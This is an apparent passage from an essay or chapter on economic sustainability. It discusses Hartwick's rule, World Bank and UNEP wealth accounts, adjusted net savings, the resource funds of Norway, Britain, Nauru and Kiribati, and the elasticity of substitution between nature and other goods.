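Pezzey proved that this second failure can't happen if an economy maximises well-being discounted at a constant rate. Negative net investment then means that current well-being is higher than the economy can sustain. A finance minister who believes the economy works roughly like this can treat negative net investment as a warning, but should not take positive net investment as proof of sustainability. The same caution applies to comprehensive wealth, which adds up produced, natural and human capital and net foreign assets.

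### Many stocks, and stocks without substitutes

Hartwick's proof covered an economy with one kind of machine and one mineral. Dixit, Hammond and Hoel, in *On Hartwick's Rule for Constant Utility and Regular Maximin Paths*, extended it to any number of stocks. The rule then requires the total value of net investment to be zero, counting depletion as negative investment. A country could lose some oil and forest in a year and make up for both by adding to its roads and scientific knowledge.

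They also found, more generally, that if prices are competitive, well-being stays constant if and only if the present value of net investment stays constant, whether or not it is zero. Asheim and colleagues use an economy with only machines to show that only a value of zero gives a path that is fair, efficient and permanent. If the value is positive, people can keep consumption steady forever, but they pile up machines that nobody ever benefits from. If it is negative, they can keep consumption steady only until the machines run out.

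Hartwick's rule can work even when machines can't replace nature. Asheim and colleagues showed this with a model in which each unit of output needs one unit of a renewable resource, so extra machines are useless without the resource. The rule has a reputation as the formula for weak sustainability because many writers have assumed that it works only if machines can replace nature.

Suppose a stock of N fish grows back by N × (4 − N) each year. A stock of 1 then regrows by 3, so people with just enough boats and other machines can catch 3 and produce 3 each year forever. More boats would not help them, and neither would letting the fish decline. If they tried to produce 5, they would need to catch more than 4, the most the fish can regrow in a year, and the stock would disappear. Hartwick's rule holds if they keep producing 3, because the stocks of fish and machines stay constant and net investment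 in each is zero. Daly, who argued that boats and fish are complements, would have recommended the same path.

This result is real, but it makes the rule less useful than it may sound, because fish grow back and oil does not. If each unit of output needed a fixed amount of oil, no positive level of consumption could last for ever, and the rule would have nothing to describe. Asheim and colleagues therefore replace substitutability with a weaker requirement called eventual productivity, which means that some efficient path from the present stocks keeps well-being constant for ever.

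The rule is also compatible with protecting nature for another reason. *Hartwick's rule and maximin paths* considers people who enjoy a natural resource left in place, such as a forest. If extra consumption is a poor replacement for that enjoyment, the best policy for the worst-off generation is to preserve a critical amount of the resource forever. This limit follows from what people value, so the paper doesn't need a separate rule to protect the resource.

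In the quarrel between weak and strong sustainability, people who reject Hartwick's rule therefore usually object to the assumptions others put into it, such as Solow's choice of production formula, rather than to its arithmetic. Someone who believes that nothing can replace fish will put that belief into the prices or the formula, and the rule will then forbid trading the fish away.

### A description or an instruction

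Asheim and colleagues conclude that Hartwick's rule describes a fair path but can't steer an economy onto one. Hartwick had presented it as more than a description, writing that investing all the net returns "implies intergenerational equity". To use the rule to reach a fair path, a government would need to know that markets will price everything, including pollution, correctly at every future date, that later generations will keep following the rule, and that the remaining stock can support the economy's present level of consumption.

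The proof also requires that any technological progress come from a stock of knowledge that people have built up and that the accounts include. If technology improves just with the passage of time, the calculation is wrong, and people usually end up better off than it predicts. Changes in world prices cause a similar problem for a country that exports its oil, since they can make it richer or poorer without any action on its part.

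A government that knew all these things would not need the rule, because it could work out the right level of consumption directly. Martinet moves toward such a calculation in *A step beside the maximin path*. He studies what happens when consumption or prices are slightly off the fair path, and proposes an indicator of how much consumption an economy can sustain.

Population growth causes another difficulty. If the number of people grows by 1 per cent a year and each has 100 units of capital, each must invest 1 unit to equip the newcomers. If each must also invest 1 unit of rent, a person who produces 4 units can consume only 2, instead of the 3 they could consume without population growth. Asheim, Hartwick and Mitra (2020) propose that people invest enough to cover both. This keeps income minus rent constant per head, but doesn't generally keep consumption per head constant. They argue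 that the living should make up for the population growth of their own time, but shouldn't have to protect later generations from faster growth. Barry made a similar distinction about population growth.

Solow had already defended a more modest use of the rule in 1992. He conceded that it depends on shadow prices, which measure what one more unit of a stock adds to well-being over time, and that estimating them takes guesswork. But a country has to decide how much to invest anyway, and he thought it better to base the guesswork on careful research than to fudge the decision. He wanted the US government to publish an approximate value for each year's depletion, so that Americans would know roughly how much they owed to the future.

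He also explained how to calculate the charge, which is the price minus the cost of extracting the *last* unit. In mining, that cost is usually higher than the average. If barrels sell for 100 each, and the last one costs 50 to extract while the average is 30, the rent is 50 per barrel. Subtracting total costs from total sales gives 70 per barrel instead. A government that uses this higher figure will invest too much, which is safer than investing too little.

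Solow considered investing the rent only a minimum. He expected poor countries that export minerals to want to invest more, because sustaining their present standard of living is hardly an adequate goal for them. He wrote, "The cardinal sin is not mining; it is consuming the rents from mining." This is a good standard for judging an oil fund if a government has already settled how fast to extract the oil, since every dollar it invests well then leaves its heirs with more than they would otherwise have had. But it is a poor guide to how fast to extract, because the country that consumed 6 met the standard and its people still had nothing to live on after seven years.

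Solow was more cautious about the environment, which often has no market prices to start from. He agreed with the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler that people would have to keep using physical indicators there. These indicators seem just as necessary for minerals. In the country that consumed 6, consumption and investment looked steady until the last day, but a geologist measuring the deposit would have found more than half of it gone within three and a half years.

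## Adding up the stock: national wealth and natural capital accounts

Geological surveys can show that a country's oil is running out, but judging whether the schools it built with the oil money make up for the loss requires counting oil and schools in the same sum. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) gives such a sum, called comprehensive wealth, for 151 countries from 1995 to 2020.

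### How to build the total

A statistician who wants the total takes five steps.

1. List the assets. The World Bank uses five groups: produced capital; nonrenewable natural capital (oil, gas, coal and thirteen metals and minerals); renewable natural capital (farmland, forests, mangroves, sea fish and hydropower); human capital; and net foreign assets, which are what residents own abroad minus what they owe there.
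2. Measure the quantity of each, in barrels, hectares, tonnes or workers.
3. Give each a price per unit.
4. Multiply quantities by prices and add up the results.
5. Divide by the number of people. If wealth grows from 200 to 210 while the population grows from 10 to 11, each person's share falls from 20 to about 19.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody sells a whole fishery or a workforce. The World Bank therefore values most assets by the income it expects from them. For an oil field, it takes the present yearly rent, assumes it will continue until the reserves run out at the present rate of extraction, and discounts future rent at 4 per cent a year. A field with a rent of $1 billion a year and 25 years of oil left is worth $15.6 billion. A forest with the same yearly rent is worth $24.5 billion, because the Bank assumes that most renewable resources will yield income for 100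 years.

Human capital is the value of what workers will earn over the rest of their working lives. The World Bank assumes that a woman of 30 will earn at 50 what women of 50 with the same education earn today. For mangroves, researchers model storms with and without the trees to estimate the flood damage the trees prevent. The Bank instead values produced capital as past investment minus wear and tear, and for net foreign assets it relies mostly on what countries report about their assets and debts abroad.

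The Bank stops at 100 years partly because, at a 4 per cent discount rate, everything a forest yields after that would add only about 2 per cent to its value. The cutoff simplifies the calculation, but it is odd in a measure meant to protect later generations.

### Why the total should track well-being

Partha Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler gave the theoretical reason for watching this total in 2000. Let V be the well-being of everyone from now on, with later well-being discounted. If a statistician knows how people will use their stocks, V depends only on how much of each stock they have today. A stock's shadow price, p, is what one more unit adds to V. Over a short time, then,

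ΔV = p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + … + pₙΔKₙ

where ΔK₁ is the change in the first stock, and so on. If the right-hand side is positive, V is rising. The proof is hardly longer than the formula, since each stock's contribution is the change in its quantity times the effect of one unit. If anything else that matters changes over time, such as technology, it needs a term of its own.

Unlike Hartwick's rule, this result does not require competitive prices or an efficient economy. It holds for a wasteful or corrupt country as long as the statistician predicts the waste correctly.

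However, this result guarantees less than Hartwick's rule does. V is a discounted sum, so it can rise this year even if people will be poor in two centuries. Dividing by population requires further assumptions, such as steady population growth. The formula also covers only small changes. A price is what one more unit is worth, so multiplying it by the whole stock doesn't give what people would lose if the stock were gone. For example, the last litre of water a household uses is worth very little, but nobody can live without the first few. For this reason, the World Bank says that only changes in wealth matter for sustainability and that the level has no clear meaning.

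At market prices, the country that consumed 6 a year and ran out of its resource had zero net investment until the end. At correct shadow prices, its wealth fell from the first day, because every day brought the collapse closer and left less well-being to come. But only a statistician who already expects the collapse can calculate those shadow prices, so using them doesn't remove the circularity that Asheim and colleagues found in market prices.

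### The forecast inside each price

Suppose a tonne of fish left in the sea adds $50 a year to the rent of a fishery. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the tonne is worth about $1,225 if the statistician expects the fishery to last 100 years, but about $405 if she expects overfishing to destroy it in ten. Losing the tonne this year therefore counts for about a third as much in the wealth accounts of a country expected to destroy its fishery in ten years.

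Each price depends on a baseline, the future the statistician assumes. For the first price she measures the loss against a well-managed fishery, and for the second against the fishery people will probably have. The second follows Dasgupta and Mäler's definition, but it is a bad choice for a rule meant to restrain people, because they could excuse today's overfishing by pointing to the overfishing they plan for tomorrow.

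The World Bank uses both baselines. It assumes that fish stocks will last 100 years, even though it reports overfishing. For forests that people are cutting faster than they regrow, it assumes a shorter life for the timber, based on the present stock and rate of harvest. The values for these fisheries and forests therefore rest on different assumptions about whether the resource will last, even though they appear in the same database.

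The Bank holds rents constant at present levels, so its baseline is a world in which today's policies and market conditions continue. It defends this choice as the least subjective of countless possible futures. This choice is reasonable for a database of 151 countries, but the baseline leaves out the effects of climate change. The Bank doubts that the 100-year life is still realistic.

The discount rate affects prices just as much. At 2 per cent, the oil field above would be worth $19.5 billion and the forest $43.1 billion. The forest would then be worth 2.2 times as much as the oil field, compared with 1.6 times at 4 per cent, so a country that cut down the forest to save the oil would look much worse.

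### Turning quantities and prices into an index

Prices also change from year to year, so a simple sum can hide a loss. If a forest shrinks by half and the price of a hectare doubles, its value in dollars stays the same. The World Bank used to correct for inflation with the GDP deflator, which measures the average price change of everything a country produces. This worked badly for oil exporters, because their deflator follows the price of oil while their people buy imported cars and telephones.

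In the 2024 edition, the World Bank switched to a formula that the Finnish statistician Leo Törnqvist devised in 1936. For two assets, with quantities A and B, it is

W₂ / W₁ = (A₂ / A₁)^a × (B₂ / B₁)^b

W₂ / W₁ is the ratio of this year's real wealth to last year's. The exponents a and b are the assets' shares of total value, averaged over the two years. Each additional asset adds another factor. The result depends mainly on quantities, since prices affect it only through the shares.

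If an asset with a 1 per cent share of wealth halves, real wealth is multiplied by 0.5^0.01, or about 0.993, so it falls by 0.7 per cent. If human capital has a 60 per cent share, a 1.2 per cent rise in it cancels the loss, because 1.012^0.6 is about 1.007.

| Loss of the 1% asset | Fall in real wealth | Rise in human capital that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
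| 99% | 4.5% | 8.0% |

These figures assume that the asset keeps its 1 per cent share, so its price must rise about as fast as its quantity shrinks. If the price rises more slowly, as it will for a wild species that nobody trades, the loss counts for even less. The formula gives an unusable result only if the last unit disappears. The total for the whole country is then zero, and the statistician has to take the asset off the list.

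The formula does solve one problem from the Hartwick model, in which the wealth of the country that consumed 3 a year seemed to double in a century although its people were no better off. Capital doubled and the resource halved, each with a 50 per cent share, so the Törnqvist index is 2^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 1, which correctly indicates no change.

The better index also shows almost no change for the country that consumed 6, because it still relies on prices that were wrong from the start. Calculated from yearly figures at market rents, it is still within 1 per cent of its starting level after seven years, less than two months before the resource runs out.

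### What the World Bank found

The World Bank estimates that the world's real wealth per person grew by 21 per cent between 1995 and 2020, while GDP per person grew by about 50 per cent. Renewable natural capital per person fell by more than 20 per cent. The table shows how little this fall affects the total. The last column is a rough calculation that applies the 2020 shares to the whole period.

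| Asset | Share of world wealth, 2020 | Change per person, 1995–2020 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 60% | +9% | +5% |
| Produced capital | 32% | +47% | +13% |
| Renewable natural capital | 6% | −20% or more | −1% |
| Nonrenewable natural capital | 2% | −2.5% | −0.05% |

These effects add up to about 17 per cent. The Bank's own figure is higher, probably because the Bank lets the shares change every year and adds up countries one by one. Either way, most of the growth comes from more machines and buildings, and the loss of nature has little effect on the total.

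Sea fish are the extreme case. Their real value per person fell by more than 45 per cent. For a single asset the index follows quantity alone, so there are more than 45 per cent fewer tonnes of fish per person. The total value fell by more than a quarter, or $70 billion, according to the World Bank's web page for *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024). Population growth accounts for the rest of the fall per person.

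The value of the fish fell by about a quarter, or $70 billion, which implies that the remaining fish are worth roughly $200 billion. That is about 0.02 per cent of world wealth, judging by the Bank's figures for hydropower. By the Törnqvist formula, about a month of the world's ordinary growth in human capital was enough to make up for 25 years of lost fish. Under the weak rule this is a good trade, but someone who fishes for a living would probably disagree.

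Results also differ widely between regions. Wealth per person nearly doubled in the Middle East and North Africa. In sub-Saharan Africa it has stagnated since about 2005, because the population has grown as fast as total wealth. Between 1995 and 2020, the region's produced capital grew by 129 per cent, but by only 17 per cent per person, and its renewable natural capital per person fell by around 40 per cent.

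In some countries, GDP per person grew while wealth per person fell, which these accounts are designed to reveal. The World Bank's report gives the share of such countries as 15 per cent, but its web page gives it as more than 25 per cent. One of these figures must be wrong or use a different definition, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

The list of assets is also incomplete. It omits solar and wind energy, water as a separate asset, and fish farming, whose natural capital may be worth four times that of wild sea fish, according to a rough estimate. The World Bank measures farmland in hectares, so nutrient loss in soil affects the total only if the land also loses value relative to other assets. Dasgupta and Mäler's result holds only if every stock that matters is counted. The Bank therefore warns readers not to interpret its estimated changes in wealth as changes in welfare, though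 it hopes they at least have the right sign.

The Bank also concedes on its web page that the method treats all assets as highly substitutable and that this is unlikely to hold as nature becomes scarcer. Its economists have tried corrections that would considerably raise the share of renewable natural capital. The 2024 edition was still current in June 2026.

### Adjusted net savings

The World Bank had an older measure that needs less data. Adjusted net savings, or genuine savings, is the change in wealth over a year, which a statistician can calculate without first valuing the whole stock:

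adjusted net savings = gross saving − depreciation + education spending − resource depletion − pollution damage

Suppose a country earns 100 and saves 22, while its machines and buildings lose 12 in value. Ordinary accounts show net saving of 10. If it also spends 4 on education, uses up oil worth 15 and causes pollution damage of 2, its adjusted net saving is −3. This measure roughly applies Hartwick's rule, and the negative result means the country has not built up enough other capital to replace the oil it used.

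Kirk Hamilton, an economist at the World Bank, developed the measure in the 1990s. It treats education spending as investment mainly because governments already record it in money. *Challenges of wealth-based sustainability metrics* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley, 2024) points out that such spending is a crude proxy for human capital, because it leaves out what families spend and subtracts nothing when trained people retire. The measure also ignores new oil discoveries, which comprehensive wealth counts as gains, and it doesn't adjust for population growth.

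Adjusted net savings gives much worse results than total wealth. McLaughlin and colleagues counted 37 of 156 countries with negative adjusted net savings between 1995 and 2014, while the World Bank's estimates showed total wealth falling in only 4 of 146 over the same years. Pollution costs make a large difference, since including more pollutants turns the figures for many countries negative. The series goes back to 1970 for most countries, so economists can compare it with later consumption.

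### Two verdicts on Qatar

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its own totals under the name inclusive wealth. Its results differ widely from the World Bank's, although both organisations start from the same theory. McLaughlin and colleagues compared the World Bank's 2021 edition with UNEP's 2018 edition for 1995 to 2014. Wealth per person fell in 17 countries according to the World Bank and in 44 according to UNEP. Across the 128 countries that both cover, one organisation's growth rates explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other's.

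Qatar has the worst result in UNEP's figures, with wealth per person falling by 4.72 per cent a year, but in the World Bank's figures it grows by 3.51 per cent a year. Over nineteen years, wealth per person falls by 60 per cent at UNEP's rate and nearly doubles at the World Bank's. A Qatari minister could use the World Bank's figure to defend the country's gas policy or UNEP's to call for its end.

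The World Bank and UNEP hardly disagree about produced capital, because both add up past investment in the same way. McLaughlin and colleagues found that the gap between their estimates comes from human and natural capital. For human capital, the World Bank uses expected lifetime earnings, while UNEP uses the number of educated people and the return on their education. This difference matters a lot in rich countries, where human capital is the largest part of wealth.

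The World Bank and UNEP list similar kinds of natural capital but price them differently. The World Bank valued gas by the income it was expected to bring, so gas in the ground gained value when gas prices rose. UNEP used one average price for the whole period, so the measured value of gas changed only when the quantity did. Suppose gas per person falls by 40 per cent while its price doubles relative to other goods. Gas wealth per person then rises by 20 per cent at current prices but falls by 40 per cent at a fixed price.

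UNEP's main estimates also leave out foreign assets. If a country sells gas and buys shares abroad, UNEP records the lost gas but not the shares. This probably explains part of Qatar's result, because Qatar has invested much of its gas income abroad. Its population also roughly quadrupled in these years, so its gas per person would have fallen by about three quarters even if it had extracted none.

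Neither organisation is entirely right about Qatar. UNEP's omission of foreign assets is a serious flaw in a test of the weak rule, which allows a country to replace its gas with such assets. The case for fixed prices depends on whose wealth is being measured. A higher gas price is a real gain for an exporter, who can buy more with each shipload, but the world has no more gas, and buyers lose what sellers gain.

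Newer editions of the World Bank's and UNEP's wealth accounts may disagree less. Since the World Bank adopted the Törnqvist index, a higher gas price no longer raises real wealth by itself, which brings its method closer to UNEP's. UNEP has also published a newer edition, the *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023*. But the two organisations still have no common standard for measuring wealth. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend creating one, modelled on the standard for GDP.

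### What official accounts include

Governments calculate GDP according to the System of National Accounts, an international standard that also covers balance sheets of assets. An asset belongs on the balance sheet if someone effectively owns it and can benefit from it economically. According to the World Bank, this includes farmland, timber, oil reserves and fish stocks that a government manages, but not the high seas, the atmosphere or minerals that would cost too much to extract. The carbon budget in the German court case would therefore not appear on Germany's balance sheet, although the judges found that people's freedom in the 2030s depended on it.

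The United Nations has a companion standard for nature, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting, which has two parts. The Central Framework keeps the same list of assets and explains how to measure them in physical units and in money. Ecosystem Accounting, from 2021, also includes services that nobody sells, such as recreation in a forest or the protection that mangroves give a coast. Neither part counts human capital as an asset.

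The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the national accounts standard in 2025, which counts renewable energy resources, such as a river that can drive turbines, as assets. The new version also treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, so a country that pumps out its oil will report a lower net domestic product, though its GDP will not change. This partly addresses the Brundtland commission's complaint about forestry accounts. Human capital remains outside the core accounts, but the standard recommends ways to measure it in supplementary accounts, which Canada and the United Kingdom already produce.

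Countries are due to adopt the new standard around 2029 or 2030, so in 2026 most official balance sheets still follow the 2008 version. Many are incomplete even by its rules. The World Bank found that most of the 43 countries that report balance sheets to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had gaps in their natural capital data. Chile, Colombia, Iceland, Switzerland and Türkiye reported no natural capital data.

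Environmental accounts are more common, but few give monetary values. In a 2023 UN survey, 90 countries had some part of the Central Framework in place and 35 had some part of Ecosystem Accounting. Only 22 had put a monetary value on their timber and 15 on their water. Most countries thus measure their resources in units such as tonnes and hectares, without prices. They can check whether a particular forest is shrinking, as the strong rule requires, but they can't yet work out from their own accounts whether they have kept the weak rule.

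## Checking the exchange against the record: Norway, Britain and Nauru

Several countries have already used up much of a valuable resource, and even without full accounts we can look at what their people got for it. Solow did this for North Sea oil in his 1991 lecture. He thought Margaret Thatcher's government had wasted Britain's share on consumption and unemployment. He said the Norwegians had tried hard to invest their oil revenue. He didn't know how well they had succeeded, but he was willing to bet that they had done better than Britain.

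He won the bet, although almost all the evidence came later. In 1990 Norway's parliament passed a law creating an oil fund, but the government made its first deposit only in 1996.

### Norway's fund

Norway's oil fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner on 30 June 2026, according to *The investments*, the half-year report of Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank unit that runs the fund. By 30 September it had fallen to 22,014 billion, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner for each Norwegian.

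The government first uses its oil revenue to cover the gap between its spending and its other income, and deposits the rest in the fund. If it earns 700 billion kroner from oil and gas in a year and its budget would otherwise be 500 billion short, it deposits 200 billion. If the gap is larger than the oil revenue, it withdraws the difference. Under a spending rule that parliament adopted in 2001, the gap should average no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year, and since 2017 at 3 per cent. At the fund's September value, 3 per cent is about 660 billion kroner, slightly less than the fund lost in the third quarter of 2026.

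This is close to the Hartwick rule, because Norwegians convert the oil into other assets and live on what those assets earn. So far they have spent less than they could. The fund has earned 4.5 per cent a year since 1998, after inflation and costs.

Norway has also been lucky. Deposits minus withdrawals account for only a quarter of the fund's value in June 2026. Investment returns account for about two thirds, and a weaker krone for the rest. Shares make up 72 per cent of the fund, and almost a third of those are in technology companies. Norges Bank Investment Management warns in *Key figures* that it has to be prepared for a significant decline in value. A country that saved just as carefully before a few bad decades for shares would have a much smaller fund.

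The fund invests only abroad, so Norwegians have exchanged oil for a claim on what foreign workers and machines produce. One small country can do this, but the world as a whole has nobody else to buy shares from and would have to replace oil with new equipment and knowledge. Norway's record is therefore good evidence that a government can save its resource rent, but much weaker evidence that other capital can replace oil. Norway also hasn't run out of oil yet. The government deposited another 94 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, and nobody knows how Norwegians will live once the deposits stop.

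### Britain without a fund

British governments put North Sea taxes into the general budget instead of a national fund. The revenue peaked at about £12 billion a year in the mid-1980s. Nobody can say exactly what it bought, because it was mixed with every other tax. It may have paid for benefits for more than three million unemployed people, for lower income tax or for less borrowing. Government investment fell as a share of national income in the 1980s, so there is little sign that the oil money paid for roads or schools. Shetland did better, because its council negotiated its own payments from the oil companies in the 1970s and built up a fund for the islands.

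Solow's verdict may be a little harsh, because the weak rule covers a country's whole capital and governments aren't the only savers. After Thatcher's government lifted exchange controls in 1979, British pension funds and other investors bought large amounts of foreign shares. Some of the oil income probably became foreign assets this way, although they belonged to particular investors and not to the public. Britain also has about twelve times as many people as Norway, so a fund as large as Norway's would be worth only about a twelfth as much per person.

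A more awkward problem with the comparison is that later living standards can't by themselves show whether a country replaced what it used up. Britons consume much more per head today than they did in 1991, so the generation that spent the oil money still left its successors better off. Better technology presumably explains most of the gain, and Britons would be richer still if their governments had saved. Britain also had many other sources of income, whereas Nauru had almost none.

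### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with about 10,000 people. It began exporting phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser, in 1907. Britain, Australia and New Zealand took control of the mining after the First World War and bought the phosphate at the cost of production. *Paradise for Sale* (McDaniel and Gowdy, 2000) puts the amount taken on these terms at about 34 million tons, worth more than A$300 million at world prices. In 1948, Nauruans and their trust funds received 2 per cent of the revenue. Much of the rent therefore went to Australian and New Zealand farmers as cheap fertiliser, and Nauruans never had the chance to invest it. Australia agreed in 1993 to pay A$107 million over twenty years to restore the land mined in this period.

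Nauruans took over the phosphate industry around the time of independence in 1968. In 1976 they were selling 2.2 million tons a year at A$60 a ton. They paid no taxes and got most services free or cheaply, and the government put part of the money into trust funds for when the phosphate ran out. Nauru's investments included a Melbourne office tower, hotels, an airline, a brewery in the Solomon Islands and a musical in London.

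In *Managing manna from below*, a paper on Pacific resource funds published by the Australian Treasury, Gould reports that the trust funds fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1990 to A$300 million in 2004. The musical's loss of about US$2 million was small beside this fall, and Gould describes larger causes. The trustees had put most of the money into foreign property, which made heavy losses in the 1990s, and some people made private fortunes from the mismanagement. The government also borrowed against the funds at high interest to fund its spending. Receivers seized the property in 2006, and Nauru was left with a public debt about thirty times its yearly output.

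The land is in a poor state too. Strip mining has affected about 80 per cent of the surface, according to Engineering News' *Unsustainable use of revenue from once booming phosphate sector haunting Nauru*, and most people live along the coast. Miners dug the phosphate out from between pillars of coral, which now stand bare across much of the central plateau. Gowdy was surprised to find small trees and birds in areas that miners had left decades earlier. Even so, he and McDaniel estimate that the plateau's variety of species would take more than 1,000 years to recover significantly.

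### Did the weak rule fail, or did nobody follow it?

Gowdy and McDaniel presented Nauru as an example of weak sustainability in *The physical destruction of Nauru* (1999). John Gowdy and Lisi Krall developed the argument in a 2009 article, which Butynski relayed in *No narrow escapes for Nauru* (2014). They wrote that, by the economists' own model, Nauruans were right to go on mining after independence because they were saving over 20 per cent of their phosphate income. The money then disappeared, leaving the island with neither its environment nor its fund. A blog post, *Conservation Biology, finance and Nauru* (2009), replied that Gowdy and Krall had drawn the wrong lessons.

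Their own figure counts against them, because the Hartwick rule requires investing all the rent. If mining and shipping took half of Nauru's phosphate income, the other half was rent, and saving 20 per cent of the income meant investing only 40 per cent of the rent. Saving 20 per cent would have satisfied the rule only if costs took 80 per cent of the income, which is hard to believe of an industry that made Nauruans some of the richest people in the world.

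The accounts from the mid-1980s also show that Nauru's trust funds were far too small even before the worst losses, so honest trustees could not have rescued them. McDaniel and Gowdy report that the funds held just over A$1 billion, while the national debt was more than A$600 million. The government was spending A$100 million a year and taking in A$60 million. Under Norway's present 3 per cent rule, a fund of A$1 billion supports spending of A$30 million a year, or about A$12 million if the debt is subtracted first. Nauru would have needed more than A$3 billion, free of debt, to keep up its spending without phosphate.

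Gowdy and Krall argue more convincingly in the same article that financial capital can disappear overnight. Phosphate in the ground is safe from swindlers and falling property prices, and nobody can put it back once it has been mined. A defender of the weak rule can answer that a risky investment should count for less than a safe one. This is fair, but it makes the rule much more demanding for small countries with weak institutions, and a government about to mismanage a fund is unlikely to lower its valuation in advance.

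Complete yearly accounts would settle most of the dispute. If they showed that Nauruans had invested all their rent, net of borrowing, in a sensible mix of assets and still ended up poor, the exchange itself would have failed. If net investment fell short of the rent in most years, Nauruans never tried the exchange. The government was not publishing financial data in the 1990s, and Gould found figures on the trust hard to obtain, but the available evidence suggests that nobody followed the rule of investing the rent.

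Nauru's neighbour Kiribati is the closest example of a similar island that saved properly. Its phosphate, on the island of Banaba, ran out in 1979, but a fund that the British colonial administration had set up in 1956 was still worth A$560 million in 2008. The managers held bonds and shares in more than twenty currencies, and governments withdrew very little before 2000. Later spending was less careful, and by 2008 high inflation, falling share prices and withdrawals had cut the fund's real value per person by more than 40 per cent from its peak. A phosphate fund can therefore outlast the mine by decades, but this one isn't evidence that people can live on such a fund, since it was worth only about A$5,600 for each of some 100,000 people.

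Gowdy and Krall were also certain that Nauru's people would have to move, but they still live there. For a time, much of their income came from a centre for people seeking asylum in Australia, although the IMF (2020) found that activity at the centre was declining along with phosphate mining. Nauru has started another trust fund, which is meant to supplement the budget from 2033, according to the *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* published by IFSWF, an international association of such funds.

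### Do savings predict later consumption?

A few countries can't settle whether the exchange works in general, so economists have compared savings with later consumption in larger sets of data. Under the usual assumptions, adjusted net savings in one year should equal the discounted sum of all later changes in consumption. To test this, economists estimate a and b in

C = a + b × S

S is adjusted net savings per person in a given year, and C is the discounted sum of changes in consumption per person over the following decades. If the theory is exactly right, a is 0 and b is 1, so an extra dollar saved is followed by an extra dollar of later consumption. If b is 0, savings don't help predict later consumption.

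Susana Ferreira and Jeffrey Vincent published a well-known test of this kind in 2005, using World Bank data from 1970 onward. The measure predicted later consumption poorly in high-income countries. McLaughlin and colleagues report that empirical researchers attribute this to the measure not accounting for technical progress.

The theory predicts that a rich country that consumes 100 a year and has adjusted net savings of zero will keep consuming 100. If better methods let the same people and machines produce 1.5 per cent more each year, consumption will be about 135 after twenty years. A country with the same savings but no such progress will still consume 100, and we can't tell the two apart from their savings figures. The problem is probably smaller among poor countries that export oil or minerals, because their savings differ so much that the effect of savings is easier to see.

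David Greasley, Nick Hanley, Eoin McLaughlin and their co-authors looked much further back. In a 2014 study of Britain from the 1760s to 2000, they found that savings predicted later consumption better when they added the value of technical progress. In a 2016 study of Britain, the United States and Germany from 1870, they found a stable long-run relationship between savings and later consumption, and they could not reject the hypothesis that b is 1. This is some of the best evidence for the weak rule, but it comes from three countries that industrialised successfully, and none of them ran out of something it could not import.

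Adding technical progress is also difficult because a finance minister has to guess how fast technology will improve after 2026, whereas historians already know how fast it improved in Britain after 1760. British industry also grew up on cheap coal, whose users paid nothing for the damage to the climate, so some of the growth that economists credit to technology may have come from using up the atmosphere. McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by Pezzey and Burke in which a different carbon price brings global adjusted net savings into line with ecological indicators.

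The same kind of test could help choose between the World Bank's and UNEP's wealth accounts, since only UNEP's adjust for technical progress. McLaughlin and colleagues found only nine countries whose wealth per person fell in both accounts, so at least one must be a bad guide to later consumption.

### Money kept, choices lost

Even a savings measure that predicted consumption perfectly would miss some losses. Kiribati saved much of its phosphate money in a fund, but the phosphate came from Banaba, and Britain resettled the Banabans on another island. A test based on consumption per head would count what Kiribati's people could buy with the fund's income, but not the Banabans' chance to go on living at home.

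Nauru would have had the same problem even with a perfect fund. McDaniel and Gowdy think that even 1,000 people, the island's original population, would now struggle to feed themselves there. According to Gowdy and Krall, Nauruans have forgotten the fishing and foraging skills that once supported them. A fund run as well as Norway's could have paid for imported food, desalinated water, study abroad and a house in Melbourne for anyone who wanted one. These are real choices, and most Nauruans in 1900 had none of them. But money could not let their grandchildren gather pandanus fruit on the plateau or catch the noddy birds that used to live there.

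## Testing whether one kind of capital can replace another

Even an honestly run fund could not have given Nauruans back their plateau, but perhaps enough extra income would have made up for it. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to work out how much would be enough, or whether any amount would be. Solow set this number to 1 because any other value made his problem either too easy or hopeless. That is a good reason for a theorist to choose it, but it isn't evidence of how well other kinds of capital can replace forests.

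### How an elasticity implies a critical level

When the price of nature rises by 1 per cent relative to other goods, people replace some nature with other goods. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of other goods to nature then rises. If the elasticity is 2, people switch readily and the ratio rises by 2 per cent. If it is 0.5, the ratio rises by only half a per cent because people find nature hard to do without.

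Economists usually work with the constant-elasticity function, which assumes that this number stays the same however little nature is left:

U = (0.9 × C^r + 0.1 × E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

U is well-being, C is other goods, E is what nature provides and σ is the elasticity. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are invented for this example. C and E both start at 1, so U does too. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, C^0.9 × E^0.1.

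With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. If people lose all of nature, they are as well off as before when 0.9 × √C equals 1. This gives C = 1.23, so 23 per cent more goods would make up for the loss.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and people are as well off as before only if

0.9/C + 0.1/E = 1

If they lose half of nature, the second term rises to 0.2 and C must be 1.125. If they lose 80 per cent, it rises to 0.5 and C must be 1.8. If they lose 90 per cent, the second term is 1, so the first term would have to be zero, but it stays above zero however many goods people have.

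| Loss of nature | Extra goods needed, elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 7% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 13% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 16% | 29% | No amount is enough |
| 100% | 23% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

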